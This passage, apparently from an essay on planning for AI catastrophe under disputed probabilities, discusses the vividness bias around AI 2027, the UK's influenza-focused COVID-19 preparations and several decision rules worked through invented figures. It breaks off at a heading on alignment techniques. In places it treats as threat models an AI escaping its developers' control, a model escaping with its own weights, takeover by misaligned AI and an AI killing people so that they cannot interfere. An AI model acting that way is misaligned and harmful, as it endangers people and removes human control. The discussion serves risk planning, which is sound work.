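The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, 1985). Students who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who tried to imagine vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

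This could distort judgements about AI, because some pathways make much better stories than others. A reader can easily picture a rogue system with a name and a secret plan, but may struggle to picture people gradually losing influence over their governments. None of these experiments involved experts who had studied a scenario for months, so the effect on professional planners may be smaller.

The distortion matters much less when a planner uses the scenario as a test than when she builds a plan around it. The regulator who finds a loophole in an agreement doesn't need to know the probability of *AI 2027* to see that closing it would take little effort. But the choice of plan can depend on that probability. Suppose a specialised plan would prevent 60% of the harm if the scenario is right and 10% if it is wrong, while a general plan would prevent 30% either way. The specialised plan is better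 only if the scenario is more than 40% likely to be right. If the true chance is 20% but a vivid account persuades the planner that it is 50%, she will choose the specialised plan and can expect to prevent 20% of the harm instead of 30%.

To limit this problem, Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one group write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurance companies, estimate how likely and costly each one would be. The writers could be as imaginative as they liked without having to judge the odds of their own stories. But the underwriters would still read those stories, so separating the groups would not entirely remove the effect of imagination on the estimates.

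### Building a plan on a forecast

The AI Futures Project has since written a plan as a story that begins in a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027* and describes what would happen if the United States made better decisions. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it is a "wish list" and not another prediction. The plan might also work in other timelines, but a story set in only one can't show whether it would.

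The timing is particularly uncertain. Alexander says that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and changing the story would have been annoying. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November, the whole team expected AI to replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

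A government that had followed these forecasts closely would have relaxed its schedule and then tightened it sharply within two years. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* recommends accepting that the evidence can't determine the date, and spreading work across early and late dates. Some organisations might specialise in one part of that range, as long as others covered the rest.

### The UK's influenza plan

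British officials relied on one scenario in their pandemic planning and then faced another. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of COVID-19, concludes that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. This was understandable, since influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009.

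The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2011) contained several assumptions that later proved important.

- **Spread:** officials expected that nobody could contain a new virus abroad or when it reached the UK, and that measures to slow it would have limited success.
- **Scale:** in the worst case they planned for, half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of those people would die.
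- **Treatment:** stockpiled antiviral drugs would reduce the harm until a vaccine became available.
- **Daily life:** people who were well would carry on as normally as possible.
- **Adaptation:** officials could adapt the plans to another disease, such as SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2003.

There is little reason to pay for a large contact-tracing system if nobody can stop the virus from spreading. Influenza is especially hard to trace because people usually infect one another within about three days, and the World Health Organization's 2019 guidance on pandemic influenza advised against contact tracing. But the early form of COVID-19 typically took about five days to pass from one person to the next, which gave tracers somewhat more time. The stockpiled antiviral drugs were designed for influenza and did not work against a coronavirus.

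Hallett found that the UK had neglected to prepare a test, trace and isolate system that could expand in an emergency. In February 2020, the government's scientific advisers recorded that Public Health England could handle contact tracing for only about five new cases a week, perhaps rising to 50. Officials had also given too little thought to preventing a pandemic and to the economic and social effects of the response. Hallett says the government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when it first encountered the new disease.

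Officials had considered other diseases, but on a far smaller scale. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2017) gave a figure of up to 750,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic and, in a separate entry, up to 100 for emerging infectious diseases. Neither entry covered a new disease that was not influenza but could still kill tens of thousands of people, so adding a second scenario had not solved the problem.

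Planning for the wrong scenario was only one cause of the failure. Hallett says that the UK was poorly prepared for any catastrophic emergency, and criticises confusing institutions, weak leadership and advice that suffered from groupthink. Public services were already close to capacity, and many people were in poor health. Even the influenza preparations were inadequate. Cygnus, an exercise that tested them in 2016, showed that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. A perfect influenza plan might therefore have saved more lives in 2020 than the actual one, because some of the hospitals, staff and protective equipment it provided would have been useful against COVID-19 too.

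### The Inquiry's recommendations and the response

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, Hallett recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", the most severe version of an emergency that officials consider plausible enough to plan for. She wants them to examine a wider range of scenarios for each risk, including ways in which emergencies might worsen one another, and to assess how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its consequences.

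Hallett would still have the governments plan for specific emergencies. The national strategy would keep a separate section for each type of major emergency, including pandemics, and officials would revise it at least every three years. The governments would also hold a pandemic exercise at least that often and bring in outside "red teams" to challenge official assumptions. Officials would therefore test their plans against detailed scenarios more often, but make those plans less dependent on any one scenario.

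All four governments have replied to the report. The UK government published its response in January 2025 and held a national pandemic exercise called Pegasus that autumn. Its 2025 risk register describes a pandemic without assuming that influenza is the cause. This broadens the pandemic scenario, but the register still presents each risk through a reasonable worst case, so it is less clear that the government has given up the method Hallett criticised.

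### Countries that had faced SARS or MERS

Some of the places that did best in 2020 had prepared for particular diseases, so the British failure does not by itself show that planners should avoid doing so. MERS, another coronavirus disease, caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. The table compares places with different experiences of SARS and MERS, using rounded official death counts.

| Place | Cases in an earlier outbreak | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
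|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 346 (SARS) | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 1 (SARS) | 5 |
| South Korea | 186 (MERS) | 18 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 (SARS) | 20 |
| Canada | 251 (SARS) | 410 |
| United Kingdom | 4 (SARS) | 1,100 |

After MERS, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. Reuters reported in 2020 that Korean disease specialists had held an exercise in December 2019 that imagined a family catching an unknown pneumonia after visiting China. They worked on a test for it, and COVID-19 reached the country a few weeks later. Taiwan had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019.

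COVID-19 also differed from the disease Taiwan and South Korea had prepared for. People with SARS were mostly infectious after they became ill, whereas people with COVID-19 could infect others before they had symptoms. Testing and isolation were still useful, so both places benefited from preparing for a similar disease even though their scenario was wrong in an important respect.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from planning, because Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and governments also differed in how quickly they acted and how strictly they controlled their borders. Experience of a similar disease is evidently of little use if the preparations lapse. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak and held an inquiry afterwards, but it had a much higher death rate than the Asian countries. Ontario, the province SARS had hit hardest, had let a large stockpile of masks expire.

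New Zealand's plan was also for influenza, but unlike Britain's, it included stages for keeping a virus out at the border and stamping out early clusters. The country went further than its plan in 2020, and its remoteness helped, but its officials had not started by assuming, as Britain's had, that spread was inevitable. This suggests that Britain's assumption did more damage than its choice of influenza. A planner who changed the disease in the scenario but kept that assumption could have repeated the mistake.

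Preparations that worked in one phase of the pandemic were not always enough for the next. Hong Kong kept deaths low for two years, but many of its older residents were still unvaccinated when the far more infectious Omicron variant arrived. About 9,000 people died in the first four months of 2022, or roughly 1,200 per million, slightly more than the UK's rate for the whole of 2020.

### What the pandemic comparison leaves out

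Pandemics recur, and Hallett treats another one as certain. Officials can compare past outbreaks, estimate how often they happen and discover afterwards which assumptions were wrong. South Korea could improve its laws after MERS because almost everyone in the country had survived. Nobody could hold an inquiry after human extinction, and survivors of a permanent loss of control might be unable to act on what they learned.

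Carpenter and colleagues point out that regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it, whereas analysts of advanced AI may not have thought of the relevant harm. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to expect future disasters to resemble past ones. British officials made this mistake with a century of influenza pandemics to learn from. People planning for AI have no comparable history, so they might rely on a well-known story as heavily as those officials relied on past pandemics.

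Smaller AI incidents could provide some of the experience that SARS and MERS provided. If a system escaped its developers' control but people stopped it, they could find out which defences had failed. Other pathways might not provide this experience. Vredenburgh warns that institutions can seem robust until shortly before they fail, and this would apply to a gradual loss of human influence. A group planning a coup would try to give no warning.

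After planning for the wrong scenario, Britain could still drop its influenza strategy within weeks, improvise, and eventually vaccinate its population, although many people died in the meantime. A planner facing an existential catastrophe might have no time to change course, so she has to look for dangerous assumptions in advance by changing the scenario herself. For example, if she starts with the theft of an AI model in *AI 2027*, she can replace the Chinese spies with a dishonest employee, or have the model escape without human help. Better protection against foreign hackers might not stop the employee, and limits on what people inside the company can copy might not stop the model. Comparing a few such versions takes far less work than generating every combination of parameters, and can show which part of the original story her plan depended on.

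## Comparing strategies when the probabilities are disputed

A planner can change a scenario to find out which assumption her plan depends on. If experts disagree about that assumption, she still has to decide how to spend her budget. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are disputed, and these rules can lead her to choose different measures even when the figures are the same.

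### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. The total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10 percent, and the risks from each pathway are small enough to add together. The planner can choose one of two measures. The targeted measure halves the risk of takeover by misaligned AI but does nothing about other pathways. The broad measure cuts the risk from every pathway by a fifth, including any that nobody has listed.

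Her advisers agree on the total but disagree about how much of it comes from takeover. On the takeover-heavy view, takeover accounts for 6 of the 10 points. On the mixed view, it accounts for 2, and misuse, war and other pathways account for the remaining 8. The planner could also spend half her budget on each measure. Suppose half the money buys half the effect, and the two effects can be added together.

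| Points of risk removed | Takeover-heavy view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted measure | 3 | 1 |
| Broad measure | 2 | 2 |
| Even split | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The broad measure removes 2 points on either view because it acts on the whole 10. The targeted measure removes more than 2 points if takeover accounts for more than 4 of the 10. By the same break-even rule as before, the targeted measure is better when takeover's share of the total risk exceeds the ratio of the two reductions, which here is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%.

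The choice of measure doesn't depend on the size of the total risk. Two advisers who put the total at 1% and 30% should still choose the same measure if they agree on takeover's share of it. They don't have to agree exactly, since the targeted measure is better whether the share is 50% or 90%. This planner has a harder problem because her advisers' estimates of the share, 60% and 20%, fall on opposite sides of the break-even point.

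### Four decision rules

The table applies four common rules to the example.

| Rule | Targeted | Broad | Even split | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value: highest average, trusting both views equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | Any of them |
| Maximin: best result on the least favourable view | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Broad |
| Minimax regret: smallest possible shortfall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Even split |
| Floor: at least 1.5 points on both views | Fails | Passes | Passes | Broad or even split |

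A planner who maximises expected value averages each option's results across the views, weighted by her credence, or degree of belief, in each view. If she has 50% credence in each view, all three options remove 2 points on average. At 60% credence in the takeover-heavy view, the targeted measure removes 2.2 points on average, the split 2.1 and the broad measure 2. The split's average always lies between the other two, so under this rule she never has a reason to prefer the split to both.

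Expected value also shows how much settling the dispute would be worth. If the planner could find out which view was right before spending anything, she would remove either 3 points or 2, for an average of 2.5 instead of 2. Research that was certain to give her the answer would be worth up to a fifth of her budget.

Maximin ignores credences and favours the broad measure because it guarantees 2 points. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, reasons similarly about research. Humanity could lose its future if researchers wrongly trust a method of aligning AI, while wrongly rejecting a method that works would mostly delay the benefits. He concludes that researchers should choose the assumptions that make misplaced trust least likely. This helps when one mistake is far worse than the other. But the planner could make a fatal mistake by neglecting either takeover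 or everything else, so caution alone doesn't tell her which mistake to avoid.

Maximin can also mean giving up a large reduction in risk on one view for a small gain on another. Suppose the targeted measure removed 90% of takeover risk instead of half. It would then remove 5.4 points of risk on the takeover-heavy view and 1.8 on the mixed view. A planner using maximin would still choose the broad measure, giving up 3.4 points on the first view to gain 0.2 on the second. If the planner applied maximin to final outcomes instead of risk removed, it would not favor either measure, because a catastrophe remains possible whatever the planner does.

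### Regret

Regret is the gap between what a strategy achieves and what the best available strategy would have achieved in the same circumstances. If the takeover-heavy view is right, the targeted measure is best and removes 3 points, so the broad measure has a regret of 1 and the split 0.5. If the mixed view is right, the broad measure is best and removes 2 points, so the targeted measure has a regret of 1 and the split 0.5. No other division of the budget has a lower maximum regret, because moving money towards one measure would increase the regret if the view favouring the other measure is right.

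The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed minimax regret, also identified several of its faults, which *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) summarises. One is that a view has the same influence however many people hold it. If 99 advisers held the takeover-heavy view and one held the mixed view, minimax regret would still split the budget evenly.

People can also manipulate the result by misrepresenting their beliefs. An adviser who wanted more money for the broad measure could claim that there was no risk of takeover. If the planner added this view to the other two, the rule would reduce the targeted measure's share of the budget from a half to a third.

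The advisers may also disagree about the total risk. Suppose those who hold the mixed view think it is 1 point, with takeover still a fifth of it. If they are right, the planner can lose at most 0.1 points by choosing the wrong measure, so their view has little effect under minimax regret, and about 91% of the budget goes to the targeted measure. Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the most that any strategy could have achieved. Under relative regret, the targeted measure gets only 40%.

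Relative regret prevents the most alarmed adviser from dominating the decision. However, it treats losing 0.1 of a possible 0.2 points as worse than losing 1 of a possible 3. This might suit an investor comparing percentage returns, but a planner who wants to prevent extinction should probably care about the absolute reduction in risk.

### Setting a floor

A planner can also decide what result would be good enough and look for a strategy that achieves it in as many circumstances as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this "robust satisficing" in *What Makes A Good Decision?* and propose it as an alternative to maximising expected value when uncertainty is severe.

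The choice then depends on where the planner sets the floor. With a floor of 1 point, all three options pass. With a floor of 2, only the broad measure passes, and with a floor of 2.5, nothing passes on both views. For a bridge, the weight of the traffic helps determine what is good enough. Extinction risk has no obvious equivalent, because removing another tenth of a point is worth about as much just above the floor as just below it.

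A floor can also make a small modelling choice decisive. The example assumes the effects of the two half-funded measures add up to a 35% cut in takeover risk. But if the targeted measure removes a quarter of that risk and the broad measure removes a tenth of what is left, the cut is only 32.5%. The split then removes 1.45 points on the mixed view, which falls just short of the floor. It would do worse if the two measures tended to fail together.

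### When splitting the budget is better on both views

The first part of a budget often does more good than the rest, because planners fund the best projects first. If half the budget bought 70% of each measure's full effect, the even split would remove 3.5 points on the takeover-heavy view and 2.1 on the mixed view. It would be the best of the three options on both views, so the planner could choose it without settling the dispute or deciding between the four rules.

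In this example, the split is best on both views whenever half the budget buys more than two-thirds of each measure's effect. But it can be the worst option if a measure has large fixed costs. If half the budget bought only 30% of each measure's effect, the split would remove 1.5 points on one view and 0.9 on the other, less than either measure alone. A planner should therefore find out how each measure's benefits change with spending before treating a split as the safe compromise.

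### Why equal weights are not neutral

Under the principle of insufficient reason, a planner treats possibilities as equally likely when she has no reason to think one more likely than another. This seems fair, but the probabilities then depend on how she divides up the possibilities.

Suppose the planner lists only two pathways, takeover and misuse, and gives each half of the 10 points. Takeover's share is 50%, above the break-even point of 40%, so she chooses the targeted measure, which removes 2.5 points compared with 2 for the broad one. A colleague then suggests splitting misuse into biological attacks and cyberattacks. When she divides the points equally among the three pathways, takeover's share falls to 33% and the targeted measure removes only about 1.7 points, so she switches to the broad measure even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

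Giving equal weight to every item on a published list of AI risks produces different probabilities depending on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues have four categories, so rogue AI would get 25%. Kasirzadeh has two hypotheses, so her decisive one, which roughly corresponds to takeover, would get 50%.

Giving equal weight to expert views instead of pathways has the same fault. The expected-value rule produced a tie because the planner gave each of two views 50% credence. If the advisers who held the mixed view split into two groups over whether misuse was more dangerous than war, she would have three views to weigh equally. The weight on the takeover-heavy view would fall from a half to a third, and the broad measure would win, even though nobody had changed their mind about takeover.

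Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem. Dividing the mixed view in two doesn't change what the targeted and broad measures achieve under it, so the worst result and the greatest regret stay the same. But these rules ignore how much support each view has. A planner who wants to use probabilities needs evidence about the pathways themselves, such as the estimates for the steps in Carlsmith's model. If she has none, she should at least check whether she would make the same choice if the list were divided differently.

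### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making is a method for testing strategies against many possible futures. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000, mainly for long-term policy. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes its purpose as making better decisions instead of better predictions. As Lempert and colleagues explain, people and computers work through the following steps together.

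1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways these might interact, and the results they care about.
2. A computer generates a large set of plausible futures, from hundreds to millions, by varying the uncertain factors.
3. It calculates how each strategy performs in each future, often by measuring regret.
4. Analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well across the set, then have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
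5. They use those failures to improve the strategy or suggest a new one, and repeat the test. Many of the strategies that survive are adaptive, meaning that they change as new information arrives.
6. The decision-makers choose, knowing which futures their strategy would handle badly.

Searching for failures is important because people are good at inventing strategies but tend to overlook evidence against the ones they like. A computer can look for counterexamples without that bias. Lempert and colleagues recommend including doubtful futures at first, since analysts can remove an impossible one later, but omitting an important one could hide a serious weakness.

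*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study by David Robalino and Lempert that compared three ways of reducing greenhouse gas emissions: a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Robalino and Lempert modelled how businesses and households adopt new technology, and used a search program to choose 1,611 combinations of uncertain factors that represented a much larger number. They then identified the five factors that mattered most to the decision and measured each policy's regret as those factors varied.

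They found that the combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology improved as more people adopted it or people learned about it by using it. They also worked out which probabilities would favour each policy. The combined policy was preferable if severe climate damage and technology spreading in these ways were both at least moderately likely. A government could use this result without agreeing on exact probabilities, because it only needed to know whether both were that likely.

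### Applying the method to the example

The planner's advisers disagree about how likely takeover is, but they may be just as unsure how well the broad measure works. Suppose the broad measure could cut the risk from every pathway by 10%, 20% or 30%, and takeover could account for 2, 4 or 6 points of risk, which gives nine futures. Each cell in the table shows the points removed by the targeted measure, the broad measure and the even split, in that order.

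| Takeover risk | Broad measure cuts 10% | Broad measure cuts 20% | Broad measure cuts 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 1.5 | 1 / 3 / 2 |
| 4 points | 2 / 1 / 1.5 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 / 2.5 |
| 6 points | 3 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 2 / 2.5 | 3 / 3 / 3 |

If the planner accepts a regret of up to 0.5 points, the targeted and broad measures are each good enough in six of the nine futures, and the split is good enough in seven. The split fails when takeover is a small part of the risk and the broad measure works well, because the planner should have spent everything on the broad measure. It also fails in the opposite corner of the table, where takeover is a large part of the risk, the broad measure works poorly, and she should have spent everything on the targeted one.

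A better estimate of the broad measure's effect would be as useful to the planner as a better estimate of takeover risk, and it may be easier to get. Researchers can test whether a particular safeguard works under several kinds of attack, but they can't run a trial of AI takeover.

A real analysis would need a model of how measures affect the risk, and for AI this model is the weakest part of the method. Climate modellers can rule out futures that break physical laws or contradict well-established economic patterns. Analysts of AI catastrophe have far fewer such constraints, so a computer would mostly recombine their guesses. It could still find contradictions and surprising combinations among those guesses, but not a pathway that nobody had entered. Lempert and colleagues say the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough.

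### Robust satisficing as a norm

Lempert has at times described robust decision making as a way to clarify trade-offs rather than to choose the best strategy. But he and others also recommend choosing strategies that are good enough across a wide range of futures, and the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine whether this is a sound rule. They think the case for it has to rest mostly on argument, because people have used these methods for only a few decades and nobody has yet seen whether they lead to good results in the long run.

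The main argument for robust satisficing is that a strategy which looks best on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Maximin guards against this but judges each strategy only by the most pessimistic estimate. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of plausible probability estimates to a committee, and think a good rule should give the moderate members some influence too. Robust satisficing does this by preferring the strategy that is satisfactory on the largest share of the estimates.

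But someone has to measure how large each part is. The even split's result, good enough in seven of the nine futures, depends on counting each future once. If the analyst replaced the 30% column with two columns, for cuts of 29% and 31%, there would be 12 futures, and the broad measure would be good enough in nine of them, compared with eight for the split. Robust satisficing would then favour the broad measure only because of the extra column. Counting futures equally therefore has the same fault as counting pathways equally.

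Mogensen and Thorstad take this problem further, arguing that a weight on each estimate looks like a probability that the estimate is correct, and that such weights can be used to calculate a single overall probability. If the planner gives equal weight to the view that takeover is 60% of the risk and the view that it is 20%, she is in effect treating it as 40%, and might as well have used expected value from the start.

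Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, based on philosophical accounts in which vague evidence calls for a vague opinion and no single estimate within the range is correct. On some such accounts, the weights measure how much of the range supports a strategy, not the chance that a particular estimate is right. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this is. They point out that supporters of robust decision making often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't work when an analyst counts futures instead of probability estimates, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

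### Good enough or best most often

An analyst could instead look for the strategy that is best in the most futures. In the nine-future table, the targeted and broad measures are each best or joint best in six futures, while the split is joint best only in the three where all the options tie. The split looks poor by this test, although it comes reasonably close to the best option more often than either of the others.

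Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two tests to voting systems. Counting how often a strategy is best is like an election in which each person votes for one candidate. They imagine that 60% of voters prefer a climate policy combining a tax with subsidies, while 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone then offers two versions of it with different subsidies, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and the tax wins although most voters still oppose it. Counting how often a strategy is good enough is like approval voting, in which people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of the combined policy could approve both versions, so adding the second would not make the tax win.

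This advantage disappears if "good enough" depends on which other options are available, as it does with regret. Suppose the planner has a third option, a measure that halves misuse risk. Misuse risk is 1 point on the takeover-heavy view and 6 on the mixed view, so the measure removes 0.5 points on the first view and 3 on the second. The best result on the mixed view rises from 2 points to 3, which increases the greatest regret of the even split from 0.5 to 1.5. The broad measure's greatest regret is still 1, so adding the misuse measure makes the broad measure the minimax regret choice, even though the misuse measure is not a good choice itself.

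A fixed floor avoids this. With a floor of 1.5 points, the broad measure and the even split pass whether or not the misuse measure is on offer. Lempert and colleagues usually use regret, but Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold for this reason. They also think a threshold fits catastrophes better. If climate change made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every strategy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Similarly, all three options in the top-left cell of the nine-future table have zero regret because they all remove 1 point, yet none reaches the floor.

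Lempert and colleagues defend regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Regret can also distinguish between strategies when none is good enough, whereas a planner who only checks the floor can't tell which is least bad. She could use both, rejecting options below the floor where she can and using regret to choose among the rest. Mogensen and Thorstad allow for something similar when they suggest that passing the threshold could be necessary but not sufficient for a good choice. They acknowledge that approval voting may turn out to be worse than voting systems they did not compare.

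### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who represent uncertainty with probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, think the planner can't avoid probabilities by testing many views, because she has to decide which views to include. If she added one on which takeover carried no risk, the even split would remove only 1 point on that view and fail the 1.5-point floor. Leaving that view out has the same effect on her choice as giving it a probability of zero. Bayesians would prefer her to state her probabilities openly, so that other people can challenge them. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, gives similar advice about climate policy: "do your best with probabilities and values".

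The objection is right that choosing a set of views involves a judgement about likelihood. Lempert and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that anyone who picks a strategy has implicitly treated the futures in which it fails as unimportant. To make that judgement visible, they start from the decision rather than from a probability, and ask how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. In the planner's original example, the conclusion changes at 50%, so choosing the targeted measure over the broad one makes sense only if the takeover-heavy view is more likely than not.

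The planner can often answer this question without a precise probability. Two advisers who put the takeover-heavy view at 55% and 90% would still choose the same measure. Their disagreement matters only when the range of plausible probabilities includes the point at which the choice changes. A Bayesian can accept this, because checking how much a conclusion depends on the probabilities is also good Bayesian practice.

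Suppose the planner's best guess is 55%, but she thinks anything from 30% to 70% is defensible. The Bayesian would choose the targeted measure, which removes 2.1 points on average at 55%, compared with 2.05 for the split. But if 30% were the better estimate, the targeted measure would remove 0.4 points less than the broad one. The split is never more than 0.2 points worse than the best option anywhere in the range, so choosing it gives up 0.05 points at her best guess and halves the largest shortfall.

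The Bayesian could reply that her 55% already takes the lower estimates into account, so worrying about them again counts the same doubt twice. This is convincing if she reached 55% by carefully weighing good evidence, but less so if she chose it because someone insisted on a number. Many estimates of AI risk are closer to the second case, where the split gives up little and protects against a poor guess.

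The two sides wouldn't need to resolve this disagreement if the broad measure were somewhat more effective. If it cut the risk from every pathway by 30% instead of 20%, it would remove 3 points of risk on both views. That is as much as the targeted measure removes on the takeover-heavy view, and three times as much as it removes on the mixed view.

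## Building defences that work against many pathways

A good enough broad measure would spare the planner from having to settle her advisers' dispute. To find one, she could look for steps that several pathways share. A terrorist planning a pandemic would need someone to make the pathogen and would need it to spread faster than health services can react, and so would a misaligned AI system. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA could obstruct either plan, and so could doctors who notice the outbreak early.

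### Three layers of defence

Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) attributes this to three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction. Against an engineered pandemic, prevention might mean secure laboratories, response might mean quarantine, and resilience might mean isolated communities with their own food. Many writers use "resilience" more broadly, to mean a society's capacity to absorb, contain and recover from any kind of harm.

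Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

As in Carlsmith's model, halving any factor halves the total risk, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise planners to ask which factor they could halve most often with the money they have. For a large asteroid, *g*, the chance that the disaster becomes global, is close to 100% because little could keep the effects of an impact local. Planners would do more good by spending on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies. When every layer has a reasonable chance of working, planners with a large budget should spend on all three, because the cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out.

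Planners can strengthen a layer of defence without knowing which pathway a catastrophe will take, but how much this helps depends on how the harm grows. An epidemic grows through many small steps, each of which gives people another chance to stop it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI system that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people so that they can't interfere with its objectives. This might involve only one large step, so early detection would give people less time to respond. The system might also look for survivors, and a remote shelter that protects people from a virus may not protect them from a system that can work out where they would hide.

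The framework covers only extinction. Isolated communities with stored food would do nothing to reverse permanent disempowerment. A planner worried about a coup or gradual disempowerment would need a different last layer of defence, such as courts and elected bodies that could still take authority back.

### What different disasters have in common

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each disaster into the critical system it damages, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failure of prevention or mitigation that lets this happen. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but each could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Ways of producing food without sunlight would therefore help after any of them, even if none seemed likely enough to justify the cost by itself.

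The same approach works for AI. Digital networks could carry an attack to hospitals, power stations and mines around the world within minutes, whether the attacker was a terrorist, a state or an AI system that nobody controlled. Keeping a way to run those services without the network would limit the damage in all three cases. Avin and colleagues add that a measure's priority should depend on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk, as well as on how many risks it is relevant to.

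Rumtin Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applies the all-hazards approach from emergency planning to global catastrophes. It recommends two kinds of policy. Overarching policies manage catastrophic risks as a group, for example through a single national risk assessment or a shared warning system. Cross-cutting policies deal with a particular area, such as health care or foreign relations, that affects several of the risks.

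A government could also work on the causes that different risks share. Sepasspour (2023), in *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, names geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement as common drivers. Geopolitical competition is probably the most promising target for AI planners, because less rivalry between states would make war less likely and weaken the pressure to release unsafe systems. Unlike buying generators, though, ending a rivalry requires the agreement of other states.

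### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) considers what society could do, taking as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them. It identifies three points at which people could still intervene. People could avoid a harmful use of AI by making it harder or more costly, defend against it so that it does little initial damage, or remedy the damage before it leads to something worse. The table gives one of the paper's measures at each point for two of its examples.

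| | Cyberattack on essential services | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers | Limits on automated decisions in high-stakes roles |
| Defend | AI tools that find and fix security flaws | Human oversight of high-stakes decisions |
| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals | Government agencies that remove harmful AI systems from critical roles |

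In the first example, the later measures cover more causes. Prosecution deters only people who fear prison, but a hospital generator works whether the power failed because of a terrorist, a rogue AI system or a storm. In the second example, the remedy may be the weakest of the three measures, because it works only if an agency still has authority over the systems it wants to remove. Planners therefore can't assume that measures late in the chain are always the most general.

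Bernardi and colleagues still begin with specific pathways. They recommend a repeating cycle in which people identify a risk, describe how it would cause harm, look for responses, carry out the best ones and check whether they worked. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. That capacity could help against a pathway missing from today's list, if there were enough time to complete a cycle.

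### How layers fail together

Suppose three layers of defence fail 10%, 20% and 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that a threat gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event disables all three at once. The probability of complete failure rises to about 1.1%, eleven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. The table shows the effect of one further improvement by the planner.

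| Improvement | Chance that all the layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10% |
| Halve one layer's own failure rate | 1.05% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time and has the same weakness | 1.01% |
| Halve the chance of the shared cause | 0.60% |
| Add a fourth layer that fails 50% of the time but does not have the same weakness | 0.55% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a planner might prefer an unreliable layer to a much more reliable one. The layer that fails half the time is the best choice in the table because it still has an even chance of working when all the others have failed.

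Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. In this example, the third layer would fail only about 6% of its tests. But when the first two layers have failed, there is a 34% chance that the shared cause is responsible, so the third layer fails 37% of the time. Like the probabilities in Carlsmith's model, *g* and *e* depend on what has already happened, so using results from separate tests in the formula for extinction gives a probability that is far too low. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the layers affect one another.

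### Whether alignment techniques fail together

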